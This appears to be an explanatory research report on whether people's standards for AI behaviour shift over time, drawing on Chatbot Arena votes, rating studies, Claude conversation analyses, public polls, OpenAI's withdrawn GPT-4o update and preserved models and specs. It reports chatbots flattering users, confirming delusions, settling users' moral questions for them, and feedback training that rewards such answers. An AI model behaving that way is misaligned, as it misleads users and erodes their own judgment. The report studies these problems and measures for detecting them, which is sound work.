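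Voters cast 92% of the votes in 2024, and the typical vote was on a pair that the site had shown for only about two months. The long climb therefore combines many short, overlapping comparisons. Among pairs that stayed on the site for at least six months, the rise was slower, at 1.10 points a month, based on fewer than 35,000 votes.

In their last test, the researchers asked whether the rise was common to all the models. Of eighteen frozen models with plenty of votes, seventeen showed a significant rise in "both are bad" votes, averaging 1.40 points a month. For each model, the researchers then estimated the month-by-month change using only pairs that did not include it, and subtracted that change from the model's own record. The average trend fell to 0.19 points a month.

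The correction shows that the models did not each deteriorate for separate reasons, but it doesn't show that the voters' standards caused the rise in rejections. If everyone had begun asking harder questions in the spring of 2024, rejections would have risen for all eighteen models together, and subtracting the shared change would have removed that rise too. The cause matters a great deal for the question of whether people's standards move, but it hardly matters to a company that only wants to know whether its own model has got worse, because the correction removes any shared influence whatever its source.

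People very likely rejected unchanged models more often as time went on, and rising standards probably account for much of the increase. How much is uncertain, and measuring it would require people to judge the same requests and answers repeatedly over time.

### Scientists who rated the same idea twice

For *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Lingyu Zhang, Mitchell Wang and Boyuan Chen recruited 63 researchers at Duke University, 21 of them faculty members. Each researcher rated the same short research proposal twice, typically about three weeks apart. It summarized a published paper close to the researcher's own field but by someone else. In each round, the researcher also rated six new proposals from an AI system, written in the same format. The participants didn't know that one proposal would come back.

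On a scale from 0 to 10, the repeated idea scored 0.44 points higher the second time (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01), so the true average change could well be zero. The researchers tried eight ways of handling extreme scores, and the rise was statistically significant in only one of them. Given how much the changes varied from person to person, a study would need about 200 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of this size.

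The evidence that the scores were noisy is much firmer. Their reliability was 0.59, which roughly means that 59% of the variation reflected lasting differences in how the participants saw their ideas, and the rest came and went between rounds. The researchers calculate that one person's score would have to move by about 4.4 points, nearly half the scale, before they could be confident that her view had changed.

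The word "drift" in the title therefore overstates the result, because it suggests movement in a direction and the study mostly found scatter. The result was similar in a separate group of 24 people who rated all seven of their ideas twice. Their scores rose by an average of only 0.13, which was again not significant.

The researchers also tested whether people's criteria had changed. Participants scored each idea on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, and the researchers used these scores to infer how much weight each quality had in the overall rating. None of the weights changed significantly, but the smallest p-value, after correction for testing eight qualities, was 0.071, so the study could have missed a moderate change in one or two of them. The result fits the Arena finding that relative verdicts remained stable, though three weeks is a short time for someone's idea of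 good science to change.

After the first round, the researchers tuned the program that chose among the AI-generated ideas so that its scores matched the participants' ratings. The ideas it picked for the second round scored 0.29 points higher than the first batch, but the rating of the unchanged idea rose by 0.44 points over the same period. When the researchers subtracted each person's change on the unchanged idea from their change on the AI ideas, the gain became a loss of 0.16 points.

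The corrected figure is too uncertain to support the researchers' conclusion that tuning to one round of ratings brought only a temporary improvement. Its confidence interval runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so a real gain of 0.29 is still quite possible. Much of the uncertainty arose because each person's correction relied on a single pair of noisy ratings. Subtracting the 0.13 found in the group that re-rated everything would instead leave a gain of 0.16, but this is only a rough check because the 0.13 comes from different people. A sounder conclusion is that without the repeated idea, nobody would have had reason to doubt the 0.29.

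### Standards that rose

The Arena voters became harder to please, so a company that tracked rejections of its frozen model would have got a false alarm that the model was getting worse. The Duke researchers may have become more lenient, but their ratings are too noisy to tell.

Voters who simply got used to the models on Arena would have become harsher, because the models were getting better quickly. The Arena result is therefore little reassurance that people don't just get used to whatever AI gives them. Arena could not test whether standards fall when AI systems slowly get worse, because there was no general decline in the models.

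Both studies also asked about quality, not values. Judgments of quality can continue to reflect real improvements in an AI's ability while its conduct gets worse.

One scale in the Duke study touched on values. People rated how socially, legally and politically acceptable an idea was, from 4 for something that violates no norms down to 1 for something like experimenting on people without their consent. Ratings on this scale did not shift significantly, and they were the most repeatable of the eight, although the margins of error overlap. But the repeated ideas all came from published papers, so few can have been close to unacceptable, and ratings of ideas that everyone finds acceptable reveal little about where people draw the line.

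### Judging manipulation twice

There seems to be no published study in which people judged the values in AI answers and then judged the same answers again months or years later, though the search was limited. In the experiments on chatbots and moral opinion, participants did answer the same questions more than once, but the questions were about people's conduct, not an AI system's, and the experiments lasted a few weeks at most.

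The closest study, *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), concerns manipulation. Its 25 annotators included psychologists, communication experts, teachers, parents and adolescents. They read AI-generated dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager, and marked which of 20 techniques, such as flattery, they saw in each. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 174 others over two weeks, and then the original 30 again from scratch.

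As with the overall share of rejections on Chatbot Arena, the total stayed nearly the same while many individual labels changed. Annotators applied 1,821 technique labels the first time and 1,816 the second, but on average they kept only 65% of the original labels for a technique. Flattery was among the steadiest techniques, with about three-quarters of its labels kept. Annotators kept only 41% of the labels for "liking", a vaguer technique that they often replaced with more specific ones.

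The annotators also felt more confident in their answers the second time, even though they had changed many of them. Markiewicz and colleagues interpret the changes mainly as growing skill, particularly among the experts, whose agreement rose slightly, but they acknowledge that they had no correct labels to check against. As further evidence, they report that AI models learned to detect the techniques a little better from the second set of labels than from the first. But they tested those models on the dialogues that the same annotators had labelled between the two rounds. A model trained on the later labels might do better just because it reproduces habits the annotators had acquired by then. This is a milder form of the problem with grading GPT-4 against raters who had seen its suggestions.

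After two weeks of reading little except attempts at manipulation, the annotators did not report less of it, which is mildly encouraging for anyone worried about adaptation. In interviews with five of them, some described finding hidden intent in remarks they had earlier thought neutral. However, the annotators had definitions to hand and were looking for manipulation, which is not how most people read a chatbot's answers. The researchers had no comparison group that labelled the 30 dialogues twice without the practice in between, so they can't separate the effect of practice from ordinary inconsistency. Markiewicz and colleagues cite earlier research on hate speech in which annotators agreed less with their own labels as more time passed.

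The annotators recorded which techniques they saw, how strong the influence was and what harm might follow, but nobody asked them whether they found the speaker's behaviour acceptable. Like Russell and colleagues' frequent users, they could have recognized flattery reliably without minding it.

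## What usage records, surveys and a withdrawn update show

Chatbots have been in wide use since late 2022, so a version of the long experiment has already happened, but without a control group. AI companies have records of what people asked and how they rated the answers, and pollsters have asked the public the same questions about AI year after year. In April 2025, users noticed one change in ChatGPT so quickly that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

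### Beliefs, values and actions in Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The study examined how often a conversation could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. An AI classifier graded each conversation from "none" to "severe" in three categories. The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

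| Category | What counts as severe | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | about 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | The user systematically hands moral judgment over to Claude | about 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | about 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

These are rates of "potential" distortion. If a woman asks whether her partner is manipulative and Claude declares him toxic, the transcript rarely shows whether she adopted Claude's judgment or already held it. The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion in at least one category, compared with less than 1% of those about software, the most common topic.

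In the conversations flagged for value judgments, users almost always asked Claude for a verdict, with questions like "am I wrong?", and rarely disputed the answer.

The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had taken effect. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but none of distorted value judgments. That last result is not reassuring, because they could detect a distorted value judgment only if the user recognized it and said so in the same conversation, and a user whose criteria had really changed would see nothing wrong with the judgment.

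To look for a trend, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, because Anthropic no longer had most older conversations but keeps rated ones for longer. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The researchers applied the same classifier to every month, so a change in the measuring standard can't explain the rise.

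The rise could be due to a change in who rates conversations and why. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 50 are worrying and 400 are complaints about wrong answers. If a better model halves the complaints, the same 50 worrying conversations go from 5% of the total to 6.25%. Sharma and colleagues mention this possibility, along with several others. People brought more personal topics to Claude over the year, but the rate also rose within those topics. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it happened gradually over several months.

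Users may also have grown more comfortable confiding in a chatbot or asking it for advice. This explanation is the most relevant here because it involves a shift in what people consider normal, but the records can't separate it from the other explanations.

### When people approve of what may harm them

In the same feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation in all three categories. If people give a thumbs up when a chatbot settles their moral questions for them, and human feedback training rewards those responses, the next model will settle more of these questions and users will get more practice at handing them over.

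The ratings are weaker evidence than they look because they compare different conversations rather than different answers to the same request. A person who wanted comfort and got it may give a higher rating than one whose code still doesn't run. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across topics, which makes this explanation less likely. But they couldn't observe how the person who wanted a verdict on her partner would have rated an answer that asked what she thought.

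Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's advice or adopted its value judgments. This suggests that people change their minds once they see the consequences, but the classifier often identified these cases by expressions of regret, and people who have just said "it wasn't me" about a message they sent are unlikely to give a thumbs up. The researchers had also found no confirmed example of adopted value judgments to check the classifier against. Users who had adopted false beliefs continued to give high ratings, which is also unsurprising because the signs of adopting a false belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes".

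Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a reward model would favour answers that take over a user's judgment. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw such answers from Claude, generated 32 answers to each, and had a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers pick the best from sets of increasing size. If the model favoured answers that took over, their share of its picks would have risen as the sets grew, but it barely changed in either direction. The reward model therefore neither favoured these answers, as users apparently did, nor penalised them. Training directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would give a company less protection against encouraging such answers.

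### What a company's own classifier can't settle

To protect privacy, nobody read the 1.5 million conversations. One Claude model discarded those that seemed irrelevant, and another graded the remaining 110,233. On 50 conversations that people had also graded, the second model gave exactly the same grade 74% of the time and came within one step 96% of the time. The 96% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because on a four-step scale a classifier that answered "mild" every time would be within one step of every grade except "severe".

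Fifty conversations are also too few to establish how often the classifier raises a false alarm. If it wrongly graded one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, false alarms would account for the whole reported rate of severe value distortion. The first model erred in the other direction by discarding about 12% of the conversations that the full classifier would have graded moderate or severe. The rates are best taken as rough orders of magnitude, and the researchers warn against treating them as precise.

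A more serious problem for detecting drift is that the grades depend on a view of how far a chatbot should go in giving moral advice, and a Claude model applied that view to other Claude models. If the company's idea of good advice had slowly changed, its newest model would probably grade by the changed standard.

Outside researchers can help only partly. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic (2026) let groups from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organization METR ask their own questions about roughly 250,000 conversations. But Claude still answered the questions, so the judging was not independent, and the researchers saw only totals. Anthropic acknowledges that the results depend on how a question is worded and that errors are hard to catch when no one can read the conversations.

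Even a perfect classifier would leave the main question open, because Sharma and colleagues studied separate conversations and did not follow people over time. They can't tell whether someone who asked Claude for a moral verdict in January accepted verdicts more readily by December.

### Growing use and growing concern

Surveys can cover several years if their wording stays the same. Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organization, has asked six times whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

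| | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Meanwhile, the share of American adults who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 34% in 2025, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). It reached 44% in 2026, though Pew had changed the question by then. Concern about AI didn't fall over those years, which counts against the simplest version of the normalization story, that familiarity makes people relaxed about AI.

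Pew's results could still reflect a subtler shift in baseline. Pew kept the words the same, but "the increased use of AI in daily life" referred to far more in 2026 than in 2023, and people reported about the same level of concern. This is also what one would expect if people's reference point had risen along with AI use. A public that had not adapted at all might have been much more worried by 2026.

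Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) also shows that age groups have moved in opposite directions since 2023, although the total has stayed steady.

| More concerned than excited | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| Ages 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
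| Ages 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| Ages 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Among people aged 50 to 64, concern fell by 12 points in three years. Most of the change was towards mixed feelings, and the share who were more excited rose only from 7% to 8%. If any group in these figures has been getting used to AI, it is this one. But the fall could have other causes, and the margin of error is wider for one age group than for the whole sample.

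Young adults, who use AI more, moved the other way. Gottfried and colleagues found that 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults. In the same survey, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. This doesn't prove that using chatbots makes people worried, because an age group can contain many contented users and many worried people who avoid AI.

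Polls in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) show that the share of Americans who believed AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The decline through 2025 could have suggested that the public was growing more comfortable with AI. But among adults under 30, the share had already begun to rise by then. It was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026.

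The same survey suggests that Americans have become more accepting of AI's abilities while becoming more worried about its effects. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who said that AI does worse than people fell by seven percentage points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. A shorter series also shows worry rising, alongside use. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 55% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* reports that the figure was 44% a year earlier, and that the share using AI for research rose from 37% to more than half over the same year.

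None of these questions is about how a chatbot ought to behave. Much of the worry is about work. In Pew's latest survey, 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 64% in 2024. Someone who fears losing her job to AI may still be quite content with a chatbot that calls her questions excellent. The surveys are good evidence that the public has not come to approve of AI in general, but they provide almost no evidence about whether people's standards for its behavior have changed.

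### Age, period and cohort

Young adults' growing concern could be an age, period or cohort effect. An age effect comes with getting older, such as starting to look for work. A period effect comes from something that affects everyone at about the same time, such as the release of ChatGPT. A cohort effect is a lasting difference between people born at different times, such as those who had chatbots at school and those who didn't. The distinction matters for shifting baselines because generational replacement is a cohort effect, while personal forgetting happens to individuals as time passes.

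An invented example shows why they are hard to separate with surveys. Suppose pollsters interview people aged 20, 25 and 30, and find that 30% of each age group are concerned in 2021 and 40% in 2026. Events may have raised concern in every group by two percentage points a year. Or events may have had no effect, and concern rises by two points with each year of age, while each new birth year starts out two points higher than the one before.

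Both explanations produce the same numbers. Concern among people born in 2001 rises from 30% at age 20 to 40% at age 25, because of events in the first case and ageing in the second. The 20-year-olds of 2026 are ten points above those of 2021, because of events in the first case and their later year of birth in the second. Adding surveys doesn't help, because a person's age and year of birth always add up to the year of the survey (give or take a birthday). If events are responsible, however, concern will level off when events do, whereas the second explanation implies that it will keep rising.

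To choose between such explanations, researchers need information from outside the data, such as a limit on how fast ageing or replacement could change the figures. This works for some of Pew's results. Between December 2022 and August 2023, concern rose by at least 13 points in every age group. People age little in eight months, and few enter or leave the adult population, so the rise was almost certainly a period effect.

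The later rise among young adults is harder to interpret because people aged 18 to 22 in 2026, who make up roughly five-twelfths of the under-30 group, were too young for the survey in 2021. If the rest had stayed at the 31% recorded in 2021, nearly 90% of the newcomers would have had to be more concerned than excited to bring the group up to 55%. That is hard to believe, so many individuals must have become more concerned. But the newcomers may still be more worried than their elders were at that age.

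Either way, the pattern differs from the one in the Gulf of California, where the youngest fishers saw the least wrong. The youngest adults were the least concerned about AI in 2021, but by 2026 they were more concerned than every other age group except people over 65.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In late April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, complained of "absurd, unearned praise". The company published two accounts of what had gone wrong, which make this the best-documented case of users noticing a change in a chatbot's behavior.

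The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as another training signal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the changes together seem to have weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI had three sources of evidence about it. Results on its standard tests, including tests of behaviour, were generally good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a trial, a small number of users seemed to like the new version. Only some of the expert testers, employees who spend a lot of time talking to each new model, had doubts. They said its behaviour felt "slightly off", and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported flattery. OpenAI released the update because the trial users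 had liked it.

The experts worked with such models constantly and still sensed that something had changed, which fits the earlier finding that frequent users are good at recognizing an AI system's habits. But they didn't identify the fault, and OpenAI had no measurement to back them up, so it relied on favourable numbers and released the update. The company has since promised to let such impressions block a release.

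The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version.

Users liked the update in the trial and then objected to it within days of its release. Flattery may please people in a single answer but irritate them after many. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first account, is closer to this explanation, since it attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use develops over time. Alternatively, most users may have continued to like the update while a minority complained loudly. Neither account gives the share of users who objected.

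The users who objected were comparing the new version with the one they had used the week before, which OpenAI then restored. But GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT since May 2024, and OpenAI had made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness since then. People at the company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". If the earlier updates had each made it a little more flattering, the rollback would have returned users to a model that already flattered them more than the original did. This is speculation, because neither account compares the restored version with the one from 2024, but it shows how a successful correction can leave an earlier drift in place.

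### From too warm to too cold

Three months later, users made the opposite complaint. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users found the new model cold. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed the removal within 24 hours, after requests from paying customers. OpenAI later said that some of these customers needed more time to move their work to the new model and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

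GPT-4o may have changed what its users expected of a chatbot, so that a plainer one seemed unfriendly. But some of them may have liked warmth all along and chosen GPT-4o for that reason. The people who objected to flattery in April and those who objected to coldness in August may also have been mostly different people. The August complaints are not evidence that users had come to want what they rejected in the spring, because the GPT-4o they asked for was not the withdrawn update.

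Whatever the source of the preference, OpenAI said that the feedback had directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. This is the loop in which one model's users help set the standard for its successors, though here the company could see it happening. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

By then, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Most users couldn't have chosen it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers, and the newer models had meanwhile become warmer. The rest could also have adapted to the newer models within six months, much as the judge in the worked illustration stops objecting to a jump that nobody reverses, but the figure doesn't establish that.

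Both episodes show that users can notice and object to a sudden change in a chatbot's manner, and that a company will sometimes respond within a day or two. They don't show what would have happened if OpenAI had introduced the same amount of flattery in twenty small steps over two years. To find out, the company would have had to give some users the gradual version and others the abrupt one, and compare their complaints once both groups had reached the same point. Published incidents can't provide this comparison, because they don't include changes that nobody noticed.

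## Fixed references that could reveal a drift in values

To find a change that nobody noticed, a company needs something that dates from before the change. That could be an old answer with a rater's verdict on it, an old model, a document stating how the company wanted its models to behave, or a person who has hardly used AI. Each keeps one thing fixed while other things change, so a company will probably need several.

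### Old answers with old verdicts

The easiest reference to keep is a saved answer with its original score. The Duke researchers used one to correct their scores for new ideas, and the Chatbot Arena study made a similar correction.

Whether this kind of correction works depends on what has changed in the judge. Suppose a rater scores answers for candour and agreeableness, at first weighting them 0.7 and 0.3. After some years of using chatbots, she weights them 0.4 and 0.6.

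| | Candour | Agreeableness | Total, old weights | Total, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old answer A | 8 | 4 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| New answer B | 5 | 9 | 6.2 | 7.4 |

The company sees only the totals. It has A's old score of 6.8 on file, finds that she now gives A 5.6, and concludes that she has become 1.2 points harsher, so it adds 1.2 to all her new scores. That restores A to 6.8 but raises B from 7.4 to 8.6. She would have given B 6.2 with her old weights, so the correction doubles the error in B's score from 1.2 points to 2.4.

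If she really had become harsher and marked every answer down by 1.2, she would have given B 5.0, and adding 1.2 would have produced the right score. Correcting by a constant works when only the judge's threshold has moved. It fails here because moving 0.3 of the weight from candour to agreeableness changes an answer's total by

0.3 × (agreeableness − candour),

which is −1.2 for A and +1.2 for B. The correction taken from A would be right for B only if the two answers had the same balance of the two qualities. If AI systems have been growing more agreeable, old and new answers won't have the same balance.

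Her new preference for B over A reveals the change. If the company had stored the two answers as a pair, with her verdict that A was better, it could show her the pair again and see her verdict reverse, which a moved threshold could not cause.

Not every pair of answers would reveal the change. If A leads by c points on candour and B leads by g points on agreeableness, A wins as long as the weight on candour is above g/(c + g). For the pair in the table, this threshold is 0.625, and her weight on candour crossed it in falling from 0.7 to 0.4. If A had led by 5 points and B by 3, the threshold would have been 0.375, and she would still choose A. If one answer is better on both qualities, no change in the weights will reverse the verdict.

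The company should store pairs that set one value against another, chosen so that some would reverse after a small change in the weight raters give each value and others only after a large one. The pairs on which raters' preference reverses will show roughly how far those weights have moved. Nobody can measure a rater's weights directly, but the company can pick some pairs that split its first raters 60 to 40, some that split them 75 to 25, and some 90 to 10.

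### Old models

Researchers need an old model itself, not just its stored answers, to find out how it would have responded to a question that nobody asked it. They lose that ability when a company withdraws the model, as happened with GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2020.

Between June and October 2021, Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues asked an early version of GPT-3 to summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works that expressed clear values (*The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, 2026). One was an Australian firearms law that makes gun ownership a privilege subject to public safety. According to GPT-3's summary, the law would lead to confiscation and the end of the right to self-defence, and Australians should tell their representatives to vote against it. GPT-3 also turned a feminist critique by Simone de Beauvoir into dating advice. Summaries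 of United Nations documents preserved the original values better, perhaps because people from many countries had agreed on the wording. The researchers use "value drift" to mean a change in values between a text and its summary, not a change over time.

Johnson and colleagues say that the original model no longer exists and that nobody can replicate their tests exactly. They published all the outputs, so anyone can still read the summary of the gun law. But they had limited access and ran each English text only six times, and they chose their examples to illustrate what GPT-3 could do, not how often it did it. Nobody can now run the gun law 600 times through that version of GPT-3 to find out how common the warning was, or ask it for advice about a quarrel and count the compliments. Even in 2021, OpenAI kept changing the model without documenting the changes, and the researchers noticed in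 July that its answers had improved.

Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every model it has released, and of every model it uses significantly in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. The blogger thezvi called this a step beyond anything seen at other AI companies in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, and asked for practical ways to keep old models accessible as well.

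Anthropic's promise doesn't include access to retired models. The company says the cost of offering models to the public rises roughly in proportion to their number, and it lists restricted research on past models among the downsides of retiring them. So far it has made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying subscribers can still use the model, and developers can apply for access. Anthropic chose it partly because users loved its character, and doesn't promise the same for other models. That is a sensible way to please customers, but someone looking for drift would also want access to less popular models.

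A model can change while its name stays the same. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that GPT-5.2 Instant received new personality instructions on 22 January 2026 and another tone adjustment on 10 February. OpenAI also reduced the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on hard questions, partly by mistake, and then restored some of it. A researcher who compared "GPT-5.2" in December with "GPT-5.2" in March would have been comparing different systems. Models with published weights are a safer reference because anyone can keep a copy. OpenAI released two in August 2025, though they are not the ones most people talk to in ChatGPT.

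Even perfectly preserving a model keeps only the system's side of the comparison fixed. A rater in 2030 who compares answers from 2025 with new ones will judge both by her 2030 standards. If she has come to like flattery, she will probably say the new model is better.

### Dated statements of intended values

A written statement of how a model should behave doesn't depend on anyone's memory. OpenAI has published its Model Spec since 2024, and Anthropic published the current version of its constitution for Claude in January 2026. Anthropic says publishing the constitution lets people tell which of Claude's behaviours it intended. Since the text has a date, people can also use it later to check whether those intentions have changed.

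The Model Spec is the easier of the two to use this way. OpenAI keeps a public archive of every released version starting with the second, from February 2025, and publishes release notes describing what changed in each update. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI added a section that discourages the model from fostering emotional reliance on itself.

The weakness is that the Spec follows the models fairly closely. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Spec usually describes behaviour zero to three months ahead of the company's current models. If training teaches a model something that conflicts with the Spec, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and may fix it by changing either the model or the Spec. A model could therefore stay close to the latest Spec for years while both changed a great deal. OpenAI argues that published rules constrain change because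 people have to make each change openly. That is an advantage over a rater's unwritten standard, but only if someone compares new models with old versions of the Spec.

OpenAI's published test judges old models by the new version of its Model Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) used 596 prompts that cover every section of the Spec dealing with text. GPT-4o complied on 72% of them, and the much newer GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. They think most of this increase is real improvement, but they expected some increase just because OpenAI had changed the Spec since it trained the older models.

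An invented example has a model and a Spec from 2025, and a model and a Spec from 2026. Scoring both models against both Specs would help to separate changes in the models from changes in the Spec.

| | Complies with 2025 Spec | Complies with 2026 Spec |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 model | 85% | 72% |
| 2026 model | 70% | 87% |

Judged by the right-hand column alone, the newer model appears to be 15 points better. With both columns, each model seems to suit the Spec of its own year, and the company seems to have changed its mind about what it wants. If the 2026 model had scored 90% on the 2025 Spec, it would have been better by either standard. Outsiders can use the archive to run this test too, since OpenAI has put the Spec in the public domain.

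Anthropic's constitution raises a different problem, because AI models helped write it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its authors. The models commented on drafts and often wrote first-draft text for the human authors. Anthropic then uses the document in training. Fortune (2026) reports that the model criticizes and revises its own answers according to the constitution's principles. One generation of models therefore helps write the standard used to train the next. Askell and colleagues hope that a future version might include contributions from the very model being trained.

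This doesn't mean that Claude has moved Anthropic's values. People led the writing and revised the drafts, and a model may suggest a clearer sentence without changing its meaning. But the acknowledgements don't identify the passages that came from Claude, so readers can't check whether it changed the meaning. It would be easy to record each passage a model drafted and what the human authors changed.

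The document's form also affects how well it can reveal drift. The 2023 version was a list of principles from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The new one runs to more than 80 pages and mostly favours good judgment over rules. Askell and colleagues concede that rules make violations easier to identify, and that relying on judgment makes behaviour harder to evaluate. They write, for instance, that they don't want Claude to be obsequious. Readers decide how much flattery that word allows, so it could stay in the document for twenty years while they came to think that three compliments per answer were ordinary politeness. Worked examples help to fix the threshold, and the Model Spec has them, usually with one answer that complies and one that doesn't.

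### People who have adapted less

Someone who rarely uses AI can judge a chatbot by expectations she formed elsewhere, such as how much praise she would accept from a doctor or a shop assistant. In the worked illustration, a judge who rarely used AI noticed a drift that regular users missed. Such people are still common. In 2026, more than half of American adults told Pew that they had never used ChatGPT, though some of them may have used other chatbots.

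People who rarely or never use AI will become harder to find and less like everyone else. Non-users are older than users on average, and some avoid AI because they dislike it. They also read AI-written text, whether or not they know it, and serving on the panel exposes them to more. Infrequent users may have steadier criteria but notice less, as Russell and colleagues found with AI-written articles, so someone should point out the features of an answer to them before asking whether it is acceptable.

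A gap between AI users and non-users at one moment proves little, because the two groups may always have differed. A gap that widens from year to year is better evidence, and it's worth recording how much AI each person uses at every round.

The same reasoning applies to panels from different cultures. Suppose that in a country where most people use chatbots, the share who prefer a candid answer to an agreeable one falls from 70% to 55% in three years. In a country where few people use them, it falls from 60% to 55%. Both countries end at the same figure, but the first fell 10 points further. This suggests that AI use caused the difference, unless something else changed in the first country and not in the second. If both had fallen by 15 points, the cause might be a worldwide trend unrelated to AI, or people in both countries might have been talking to the same few chatbots.

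The World Values Survey already provides a reference of this kind for broader values, including people's views on religion, family, politics and social norms. It has run for more than four decades and covered over 120 countries, and most of its seventh round took place before ChatGPT appeared. Johnson and colleagues used that round to check which of GPT-3's summaries had moved away from the views common in a text's own country and towards those common in the United States. They treat the survey as a record of what people believe and don't claim that those beliefs are right. However, the survey doesn't cover how a chatbot should talk to its users.

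Researchers can also put the survey's questions to a language model and compare its spread of answers with each country's. Johnson (2026) built a benchmark that does this in *Measuring the Machine*. LaMDA, an early Google model, gave divergent answers when she asked about family in nearly equivalent ways that used "important", "not important" or "unimportant", so her benchmark averages over several phrasings. Anyone who repeats such a test years later has to use the same phrasings, or the change in wording may look like a change in values.

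Human panels are slow and expensive, and language models could play the panel members instead. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) tested this in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*. They created about 1,200 characters based on real respondents to the World Values Survey, gave each one the respondent's background and values, and had three models play them in roughly 4,000 conversations on subjects such as retirement age and farmers' use of water. More than half of the characters failed to express their assigned values from the start, and only 2 to 7% drifted later. Moderate characters tended to become more traditional and more concerned with security than the people they represented. A simulated panel like this would stay fairly stable over the conversations, but many of its members would express the wrong values throughout.

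### Language models as judges

Researchers and hobbyists have built a few language models trained only on text written before a certain date, mostly to study the past. If that date is before late 2022, the text comes from a time when almost nobody had a chatbot, and in principle the model could be used to judge whether an answer would have seemed flattering then.

A model trained only on text up to 1913 would reproduce that period's opinions about women and empire along with its ideas about politeness, so 2021 would be a better cutoff. Such a model also reflects what people wrote, which is not quite what they thought, and it reflects some people much more than others. For example, about 93% of GPT-3's training text was in English.

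A model fresh from its first training is also hard to use as a judge, because it continues text rather than giving verdicts. Developers usually turn it into a judge by training it further on examples of questions and good answers, but if people or models of today write the examples, the model learns today's standards from them. One way to avoid this is to show the model an exchange without further training and measure the probability it assigns to different continuations, such as a remark that the speaker was being sincere or that he was flattering someone. The early GPT-3 would have suited this method well, because its training data dated from 2019 or before and OpenAI had done little to adjust its behaviour.

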